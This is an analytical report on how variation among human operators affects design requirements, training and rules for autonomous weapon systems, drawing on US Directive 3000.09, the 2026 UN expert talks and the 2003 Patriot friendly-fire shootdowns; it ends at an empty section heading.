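# How differences between human operators affect the requirements for autonomous weapon systems

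## What the operator of an autonomous weapon does, and how operators differ

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly to protect ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the war in Ukraine has sped up work on new ones. Designs and rules for these weapons usually depend on a trained person to watch the weapon, understand it and stop it if it goes wrong. People differ in how well they do this, and the same person does it better at some times than at others. These differences affect what designers can require of the weapon, the training and the rules for its use.

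The decision window is the time between the moment an operator could notice a problem and the moment the attack can no longer be stopped. In a hypothetical case, an air-defence crew have put their battery in automatic mode because missiles have been arriving faster than people can aim at them. The software classes a friendly aircraft with a silent transponder as a missile, and the crew have eight seconds before the battery launches an interceptor that nobody can recall. In that time, an operator has to notice the warning, doubt it, check it against something else and press the stop control. An operator who takes six seconds can prevent the launch, but one who takes ten is too late, and the crew shoot down their own side. US Patriot batteries did shoot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

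### Weapon types and the loop

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. They classify weapons mainly by what the operator does rather than by how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself after activation. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Schraagen stresses in *Bounded Autonomy* that the power to override a weapon does not make it semi-autonomous. The definitions above are from the January 2023 directive; in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for an updated version.

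Much of the public debate uses a second set of terms, which describes a human as in, on or out of the decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the two sets as shown in the first two columns below.

| Weapon type | Position of the human | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
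| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or target group | No attack | Guided missile fired at a chosen ship |
| Operator-supervised | On the loop | Watches, and can stop an engagement | The attack goes ahead | Phalanx ship-defence gun in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Out of the loop | Sets limits and activates | The attack goes ahead | Harpy drone on a search for enemy radars |

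Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the "loop" terms. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, objects that "loop" suggests a constant human oversight that even ordinary guided weapons lack. The objection is fair as a point about policy, but the terms are still useful for studying operators because they distinguish what happens when the person fails to act. If an operator looks away for ten seconds, this delays a semi-autonomous weapon but lets an operator-supervised one fire.

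The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but users reportedly have an operator make the final decision on each target. The same machine can therefore belong to two categories, depending on the orders its users follow. An operator's selection can also become outdated. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, while a model of tank is only a class. In Just Security's example, a drone swarm is sent towards a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The definitions don't settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one based on the operator's original selection.

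Some scholars use a much stricter definition of autonomy, which requires that the machine can learn or set its own goals. Schraagen declines to use this definition because no weapon now in service would meet it, and calling these weapons something else would not make them less lethal.

### Systems that only recommend

Decision-support systems are often confused with autonomous weapons, but they only gather sensor data and recommend targets to people, who then decide whether to attack and with what. Their users also often have more time than operators of autonomous weapons. Schraagen notes that a military targeting process can involve hundreds of people over months and use automated tools at many points.

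Much of the evidence about how people check a machine's judgement in war comes from decision-support systems, where a person has to act on a recommendation before anyone is killed. Applying this evidence to autonomous weapons requires some care. Accepting a recommendation is quite similar to approving a target for a semi-autonomous weapon, but much less similar to using the emergency stop on an operator-supervised weapon, which will attack unless the operator intervenes.

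Two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that software able to select targets and direct weapons at them without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. This follows from the directive's test, which is based on what a system does, not what it is made of. A recommendation tool that waits for a person's decision would not meet that test.

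In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the US military envisions a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If this shift happens, people who now approve recommendations will instead watch for mistakes.

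### The operator's tasks

An operator's job begins before any target appears. Ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper fire at whatever matches a profile, for instance a certain speed and angle of approach, and Schraagen explains that operators set the minimum and maximum values. The guns will also destroy a friendly object that fits the profile, so setting a limit slightly too wide is a mistake, and it can go unnoticed for hours.

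*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of use as a form of human control in their own right. Users can also control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out, and supervise the weapon while it runs. Stricter limits and tighter control of the surroundings make the outcome depend less on the reflexes of whoever is on watch, which is probably the study's most useful point for a designer worried about differences between operators.

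The operator next activates the weapon. Horowitz describes how a crew normally controls the Phalanx, a ship's gun, directly, and the operator switches it to automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track. The operator then does not know exactly what the gun will hit, or when, or where, and so has to judge a forecast of what it will do. Boulanin and colleagues regard this ignorance as the core problem of autonomous weapons. It lasts for seconds or minutes with a ship's gun, but with other weapons hours or even months could pass between activation and the use of force. For some weapons, activation is also the last thing the operator does. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that looks for its own target after launch and can't be called back because radio links are jammed. Skill at monitoring and stopping a weapon is useless with such a missile, and the operator can affect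 the outcome only through the decision to launch.

When there is a link between the operator and the weapon, the operator monitors the weapon and intervenes when needed, instead of working it by hand. Engineers call this supervisory control. The operator may have nothing to do for long stretches, which makes the work hard in a way that manual gunnery is not.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon then approves attacks, while the operator of an operator-supervised weapon can stop them. Someone who is good at one task is not necessarily good at the other. A slow, careful person may be excellent at approving targets but dangerous when there are only eight seconds to stop an attack. Stopping an attack also depends on the equipment. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a supervisor can veto an attack only with both the time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so.

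Finally, the operator reports what the weapon fired at, which warnings looked false, and who pressed stop and why. These reports are easy to neglect during a war. When a crew reports no false alarms, someone has to compare its reports with the weapon's own data to tell whether there were none or the crew missed them.

The commander decides whether the weapon may be used, for what mission and under which rules, while the operator activates it, watches it and stops it. Horowitz finds that on a ship with a Phalanx gun, both the command that authorises its use and the person who switches it on exercise human judgement. This division of work varies between weapons. CSIS describes drone crews in the war in Ukraine in which a pilot flies the aircraft and a commander in the same small team decides whether to engage. Anduril, by contrast, describes teams of drones "under the command of a single human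 operator", who may end up doing much of both jobs. Any rule about "the human" therefore needs to specify which of these people it covers.

### Why "a human shall supervise" is not yet a requirement

In engineering, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do, under stated conditions, that a test can check. "A human shall supervise the weapon" is too vague to test. A tester would need to know whether the operator should be the best instructor at the weapons school or a conscript eight weeks into service, and whether that person should have slept. The tester would also need to know how many seconds the operator will have, and how many mistaken launches out of a hundred may go through before the weapon fails the test.

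A better requirement might be that certified operators shall halt at least 95 per cent of mistaken launches within eight seconds, at any hour of a six-hour watch and with no advance warning. The figures are illustrative, but a test could show whether operators meet this requirement.

A requirement that sets only an average success rate doesn't account for differences between operators. Suppose that 90 of 100 certified operators each stop a mistaken launch 99 times in 100, and the other ten each do so 60 times in 100. The average is (90 × 99 + 10 × 60) / 100, or 95.1 per cent, so the weapon would meet a requirement for a 95 per cent average even though one operator in ten lets through four mistaken launches in ten. A requirement that covers the user population, meaning the whole range of people who will operate the weapon, has to set some limit for the weakest operators as well as for the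 average.

### Four kinds of variation

Two operators can pass the same course, yet one reads a crowded radar picture at a glance while the other works through it track by track. An armed force can respond by choosing operators more strictly, training the slower ones for longer, or buying a display that both can read quickly.

An operator's performance also varies over time. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven. Their commanders would have learned little about how the soldiers performed in the twentieth hour by testing them after a night's sleep. Stricter selection does not help much with fatigue, since even the best operators get tired. Shorter watches might help, and so might testing operators near the end of a watch.

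Crews and units differ even when their members are equally good. According to CSIS, a single strike by a small first-person-view drone takes a team of three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer, someone who watches the sensor feeds and the commander. The person watching the sensors might report any doubt immediately in one crew but wait for the commander to ask in another. Individual test scores would not reveal this difference, so testers have to assess the crew as a whole.

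Armed forces also differ in doctrine, training and what they permit. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is a disputed example. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes from start to finish. As Just Security recounts, a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously there, which STM disputes. Whatever happened, a company that designs a weapon around its own country's operators cannot assume that the buyer's operators will have the same training or will control the weapon at all.

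### Ability and values

Each of the four kinds of variation can concern either ability or values. Operators differ in ability when one sees what is going on faster or more accurately than another, and in values when they see the same thing but disagree about what to do. Suppose two operators looking at the same screen correctly judge that a truck is probably carrying ammunition and that two civilians are standing beside it. One approves the strike and the other refuses, because they disagree about how sure one must be before killing, or about how much harm to bystanders destroying the truck would justify.

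Training may well narrow the first sort of difference. Practice makes slow operators faster, and their answers can be checked, since the object on the radar either was a friendly aircraft or was not. With the truck, there is often no right answer to check against. An armed force can train all its operators to apply one threshold, and they will then behave more alike. But someone has to choose that threshold, so the disagreement moves from the operators to the officials who write the rules.

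Not everyone wants to eliminate this sort of variation. Boulanin and colleagues say that one ethical drawback of autonomous weapons is that they remove a person's freedom to hold fire out of restraint or mercy, even where the law would allow the shot. People who use that freedom will use it differently. In a log of response times, an operator who hesitates over civilians looks the same as one who is slow to find the button, so a tester who wants to fix the second problem must first find out why the operator was slow.

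## What current rules assume about operators

Rules for autonomous weapons have so far set few standards for the people who operate them. US policy and the texts from the United Nations talks both depend on operators who are trained, pay attention and understand the weapon. Neither specifies how much training, attention or understanding is enough.

### Directive 3000.09

The main duty in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 falls on designers, who must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate". A weapon can satisfy this rule even when its operator judges badly, because the rule is about what the weapon allows a person to do.

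The controls and displays have to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will. They also have to show the weapon's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive defines an operator only as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and doesn't define "trained". If a test crew misreads a display, the manufacturer can redesign it or the navy can lengthen the training course, and either change would meet the requirement. A manufacturer short of time might prefer to repeat the test with a better crew, and the directive's wording on displays doesn't rule this out.

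The directive requires the military services to certify that operators are trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that they can exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with the weapon. But the directive sets no required hours of training, pass mark or expiry date for certificates, and no limit on how long an operator may stay on watch or go without sleep. Units also do not always meet their own training standards.

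The directive deals with operator variation most directly in its definition of "failure", which includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" alongside software bugs, jamming and decoys. Since the services have to design weapons to minimise failures and their consequences, designers have to account for operators' mistakes too. If a tired operator stops the wrong engagement because two buttons look alike, that counts as a failure even if the machine worked as designed.

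Under the same definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition gives no figure for an acceptable level. If operators perform well on average but a few perform poorly, one reviewer could accept the weapon because of the average and another could reject it because of the weak operators, both citing the same sentence.

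The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". The under secretary for personnel sets policy on training programmes, but has no matching duty to set a minimum performance for operators.

The directive covers ship-defence guns, drones and missiles, so it makes sense to leave most numbers out of it and set them for each weapon instead. A limit on screen hours that suits an air-defence crew, for example, would be pointless for a missile that its operator launches and can't call back. But the directive doesn't require anyone to set such figures for operators.

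Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials check that tests or exercises have shown that the displays, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgement. Operator-supervised weapons that protect ships, bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews if they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones. These weapons leave some of the least time to decide, so differences in operators' speed matter a great deal. The exemption is easier to defend on other grounds, since armed forces have decades of experience with such weapons, which are not meant to fire at people. The services must still test the weapons and certify their operators.

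The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need". Operators must still be certified, but the waiver removes the senior officials' check on whether the training works, and a force with an urgent need is more likely than usual to rush that training.

### Policy changes in 2026

In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period had ended by the end of September, but no new text had become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest known. The lack of a published update is fairly weak evidence that no newer version exists, because the Pentagon sometimes changes policy quietly. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the public learned of the change from a Bloomberg report in June.

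The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a December memo on a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. If the command goes ahead, it may well set or influence the training of many operators.

The April doctrine goes beyond AI that initiates actions while a human monitors. In another passage quoted by NDTV, it says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that the military must "avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Both warnings are sensible, but the first misses much of the problem. Operators can rely on a machine too much even while overseeing it, because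 of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them.

Britain faces a similar choice about whether people must keep selecting targets. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. The second option already allows a weapon to choose its own targets within those limits. A House of Lords committee was stricter in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), calling for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. If people only set limits, the armed forces need to choose and train operators mainly for their ability to foresee what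 the weapon will do, and less for quick reactions.

### The UN talks

States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the treaty has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a new measure. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has negotiated over a draft since 2024. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

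The draft listed measures to achieve this. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly unless a person is involved. Most of these measures work even when the operator is slow or inattentive.

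The draft was vaguer about operators themselves. States should ensure "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and the chain of command, provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", and take steps to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than Directive 3000.09, which doesn't mention automation bias. But "as much as possible" is hard to test, since a state that gives its crews a single lecture on automation bias could say it had done what it could. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted to turn the text into a binding instrument. In *Box IV* (2026), it asked states to delete words that set the measures on training and automation bias apart from legal obligations.

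The draft changed a good deal before the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. One change, made the day before, concerned operators. The December version had asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", according to a transcript of the session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The revised draft therefore asked only that the weapon "can be understood".

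The change is reasonable as diplomacy, since no government can guarantee what its operators understand. But it shifts the requirement away from operators and towards the weapon and its documentation. A drone with an excellent manual that half its crews have never read could meet the new wording but not the old. Governments can also test whether their operators understand a weapon.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on last-minute changes to provisions with wide support. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch does not list training or automation bias among the deletions.

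The loss of predictability is probably the most serious for operators. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the requirement for predictable and reliable targeting functions, which it considered essential for meaningful human control. If a weapon is erratic, a skilled operator may predict its behaviour hardly better than a beginner, and more training won't change that.

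The group also settled on a definition of autonomous weapons that differs from US policy. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair stated for the record that a system counts as an autonomous weapon because of what it can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone like the Altius could therefore be called semi-autonomous under the US definition if its crews mean to approve each target. The UN definition suggests classifying it as autonomous, which seems safer because practice differs so much between crews and between armed forces.

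States also disagree about what they agreed to. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. A few days later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should decide the forms and methods of human control for itself, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained about the late deletions but still wanted to negotiate a treaty based on the remaining text.

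The review conference in November 2026 didn't start treaty negotiations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. These talks are therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on how to train operators, or on how much time they need, before 2028.

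### One standard or several

Many states and campaigners want the rules to require meaningful human control, which means that people keep real influence over each use of force. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases where a person is present but can't affect much. Bode (2026), a political scientist who addressed informal UN talks in June, calls this "nominal human control", in which people seem to perform important legal and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. All three vary between operators and between situations. Eight seconds may be enough for an alert expert but far too short for someone at the end of a night watch, so whether control of the same weapon is meaningful could depend on who is operating it and when.

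The United States argues against a fixed standard of this kind. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the West Point military academy, sets out the US case. It argues that existing law already requires human judgement in telling combatants from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions, and that a fixed standard could hold back US forces against enemies who ignore it. It adds that the right amount of human input varies from case to case. A system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) used over a crowded city.

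The last US argument has some force against a rule that a person must approve every shot, since the slowest operator in a missile-defence crew might then determine how many missiles got through. It is much weaker against the December draft, which did not require this. The draft allowed states to rely on limits they had set beforehand and on weapons that disable themselves, and it used the words "context-appropriate".

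In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". This is a weak standard when operators differ in ability. Good faith is about honesty, so an exhausted operator who sincerely mistakes a bus for a troop carrier has acted in good faith. "Care" is a higher standard, but how much care a person can take depends on time and sleep. Control is easier to test, at least in part, because a tester can measure how often operators notice a mistake and stop the weapon in time.

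In a statement during the final week of the expert talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended that the text link the word "human" to both judgement and control. It also wanted to keep the assurances that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission, and that people can deactivate it. By the last day, Türkiye's delegate was quoting the phrase as "control and human judgment". A government could read this as allowing a human to judge beforehand while software controls the weapon. An operator with excellent judgement who notices a mistake after launch would then have no way to act on it.

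The Lieber Institute analysis itself expresses doubt that the flexible standard will hold up without stronger safeguards, such as minimum review procedures and stricter control of the riskiest functions. It cites reports from Gaza that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target an AI system recommended. US rules differ from Israel's, but any military under pressure can loosen a standard that depends on context, because a busy headquarters can always claim that its circumstances are exceptional.

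In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini agree that one level of control can't suit every weapon and every use, but they don't want to leave each state to decide what is appropriate. They propose that the strictest level should apply by default, with looser control allowed only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles would be an obvious candidate. Even then, people would have to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong, remain legally accountable, and make the moral decisions about life and property.

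This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which seems right when nobody knows how a new weapon will behave. It also shows why the operator's ability matters legally. A person who is supposed to prevent unlawful attacks but usually notices the mistake too late isn't filling that role, whatever their official title. The main difficulty is political, because states would have to agree on a list of exceptions, and they have just failed to agree on whether to negotiate a treaty.

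Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study from the US Army War College, thinks the debate concentrates too much on the last seconds of an attack. People design a weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it, so on this view they are always in control. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define appropriate judgement across the whole engagement, and objects that the current policy explains how to get a weapon approved but gives little guidance on when and how to use it. The proposal has four parts:

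- **Certification:** the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons would take a specific course, and the Army could record the qualification as an additional skill in their files.
- **Authority:** a commander could authorise a launch after a trained and certified staff had planned it lawfully, and this planning would count as the appropriate judgement. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for very senior officers.
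- **Restrictions:** units would work through a checklist and set limits for each mission, with a few general limits on targets and situations.
- **Accountability:** units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements, and could share the lessons through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

A planning staff may have hours and several people who can correct each other, while a supervisor at a screen may be alone and have only seconds, so moving important judgements into planning would make the result depend less on one person's reflexes. The reports could also show which mistakes operators make, and the directive doesn't set up a comparable database.

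But the plan can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. If civilians drive into the search area ten minutes after launch, only someone who is watching and can still stop the weapon can save them. Deveraux supports the proposal with historical precedents, including mines, which armed forces have long used without direct supervision. Mines are an awkward precedent, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they kill civilians long after the soldiers who laid them have left.

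Deveraux's approach also doesn't remove differences between people, because planners vary too. One staff may draw a search area tightly around an enemy column, and another may add ten kilometres on each side in case the column moves. Both could hold the same certificate and complete the same checklist. The course would have to test how well planners predict what a weapon will do, as well as whether they know the rules.

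## Training and experience

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system that entered service in the early 1980s, is the best-documented case of how well training prepares the operators of a highly automated weapon. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Army psychologists spent years examining how the crews had learned their job.

### Patriot's two modes

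Each Patriot battery has a control van with a crew of three. A tactical control officer usually makes the firing decisions, an assistant helps sort the radar tracks, and a third soldier runs the communications. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back to the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps the crew track and classify what is in the air, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight. In the terms of Directive 3000.09, switching to automatic mode roughly turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an operator-supervised one.

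Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence what the software does next.

The Army at first told its crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each engagement by hand. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode too much, and then cut its crews' training and the experience it expected of them.

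### The two shootdowns

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight path matched the profile that a Patriot battery's software used for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The profile was very broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. A symbol on the screen showed the battery's crew a missile flying straight at them.

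The crew sent the aircraft an electronic query that a friendly transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The crew could not try a second, unencrypted type of query because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

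*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement and that US investigators found no negligence. The British board described the crew as fully trained. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

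It is unclear how long they could have waited. The British board puts the time for the decision at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters for training because operators can learn to hold fire and check again if they have a minute, but with ten seconds they have to recognise the problem almost at once.

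After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but had them drop their launchers to standby, which prevented the launchers from firing. A launch now needed a track that the software classed as a missile, a battery in automatic mode and a launcher at ready, all at the same time.

On 2 April, screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Readying the launchers met the last condition for automatic firing, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing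 the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a somewhat different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and alerted the command post, which made the same mistake. A second battery did too, seconds later. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as writing that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

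The accounts point to different gaps in training. If the director meant to fire, the crews needed practice in telling a false track from a real one and in recognizing that a second report might repeat the same error. If the director meant only to get ready, the crews needed to know something much simpler, which was what the weapon would do when a launcher changed status. Better target recognition would not have fixed that gap, because a crew could classify tracks perfectly well and still fire by accident.

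### What the Army's researchers found

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine destroyed Iraqi missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. This led the general in charge of Army air defence to ask Hawley's laboratory for an explanation.

The 18 per cent figure is alarming but imprecise. With only 11 cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure is also a share of engagements, so it doesn't measure how many friendly aircraft flew past Patriot batteries safely. It also excludes near misses. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* counts a third coalition aircraft that a Patriot system targeted but did not shoot down.

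The Army's board of inquiry criticised crews' practice as "rote drills" that did little to improve their judgement. Crews learned to run an air battle much as they learned to set up the launchers, by repeating a fixed sequence until they could do it quickly. The Army then assessed them on the same sequences, so good scores convinced crews and commanders that they were ready for combat. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this. Crews therefore had little reason to doubt the screen, and the researchers named automation bias as one result.

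The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both in the vans and at the battalion command post. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes constant turnover in Patriot units. Two wars contributed, but so did the ordinary personnel system, which moved soldiers on before they had become good at the job. A longer course won't help much if soldiers leave the post a few months after finishing it.

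A decade after the shootdowns, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings conducted interviews and observations at the air-defence school and in Patriot units for *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017). Warrant officers could also serve as tactical control officers, but the researchers saw only lieutenants in the post. New lieutenants had the shortest of the three basic courses, and only a fraction of it dealt with Patriot. Sergeants normally served as assistants, but in one crew a private routinely did so. The person with the authority to fire might well, therefore, have had the least Patriot training of anyone in the van.

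### How long it takes to qualify

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compares the US Army with two organisations that train people for similar work.

| Post | Time to qualify | Route |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
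| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months | 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit, first as an assistant |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

By one estimate, a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours.

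The comparison measures time spent and not mistakes avoided, so it cannot show that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length of training, and Hawley and colleagues don't claim that they have. Israel picks its best sergeants as officer candidates and the American aviation authority screens applicants before training, so their operators may be better partly because they were better to begin with. The 5,000-hour figure comes from research on expertise in general. Still, eight months is so far below every figure in the comparison that the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who thinks it is enough.

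The rule for when a course ends matters as much as the course's length. Much Army training is "lock-step", meaning that everyone moves at the same pace and finishes on the same day. Because people learn at different speeds, they finish with different levels of skill. If the course ends only when a trainee reaches a set standard, slower learners take longer but still reach that standard. This may be the cheapest way to reduce operator variation, although it makes it harder to fill posts by a certain date.

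### Why automation can demand more skill

For routine work, a more automated weapon often needs a less skilled operator. But the software takes over the easy cases, so the operator has to deal with the ones it handles badly.

Suppose 1,000 objects cross a battery's radar in a month and ten of them are ambiguous. An operator who classifies them all by hand learns from the other 990 what normal traffic looks like, and can use that knowledge to judge the ten. If software classifies the 990, a new operator has to judge the ten with almost no experience of normal traffic. The operator must also decide whether the software is wrong, which requires some understanding of how it classifies objects as well as of the objects themselves.

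Hawley and colleagues describe several ways automation hinders learning. Someone working by hand can progress from simple to difficult tasks, while an automated system may offer few tasks between watching and taking over. Displays that filter information can hide details that would help a beginner learn to recognise patterns. People who receive ready-made answers can also become passive and stop searching the screen themselves. The researchers leave open whether trainees need to learn on a less automated version first, which would be worth testing because Patriot already has a semi-automatic mode.

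For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Operators in the study averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience and trainers averaged 13.0, but the groups were too small to compare statistically. The rankings are also opinions rather than measurements of error. Still, the top-ranked problem fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18, in which the director's order had an effect the director did not expect.

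### Is a poorly trained crew the same as no crew?

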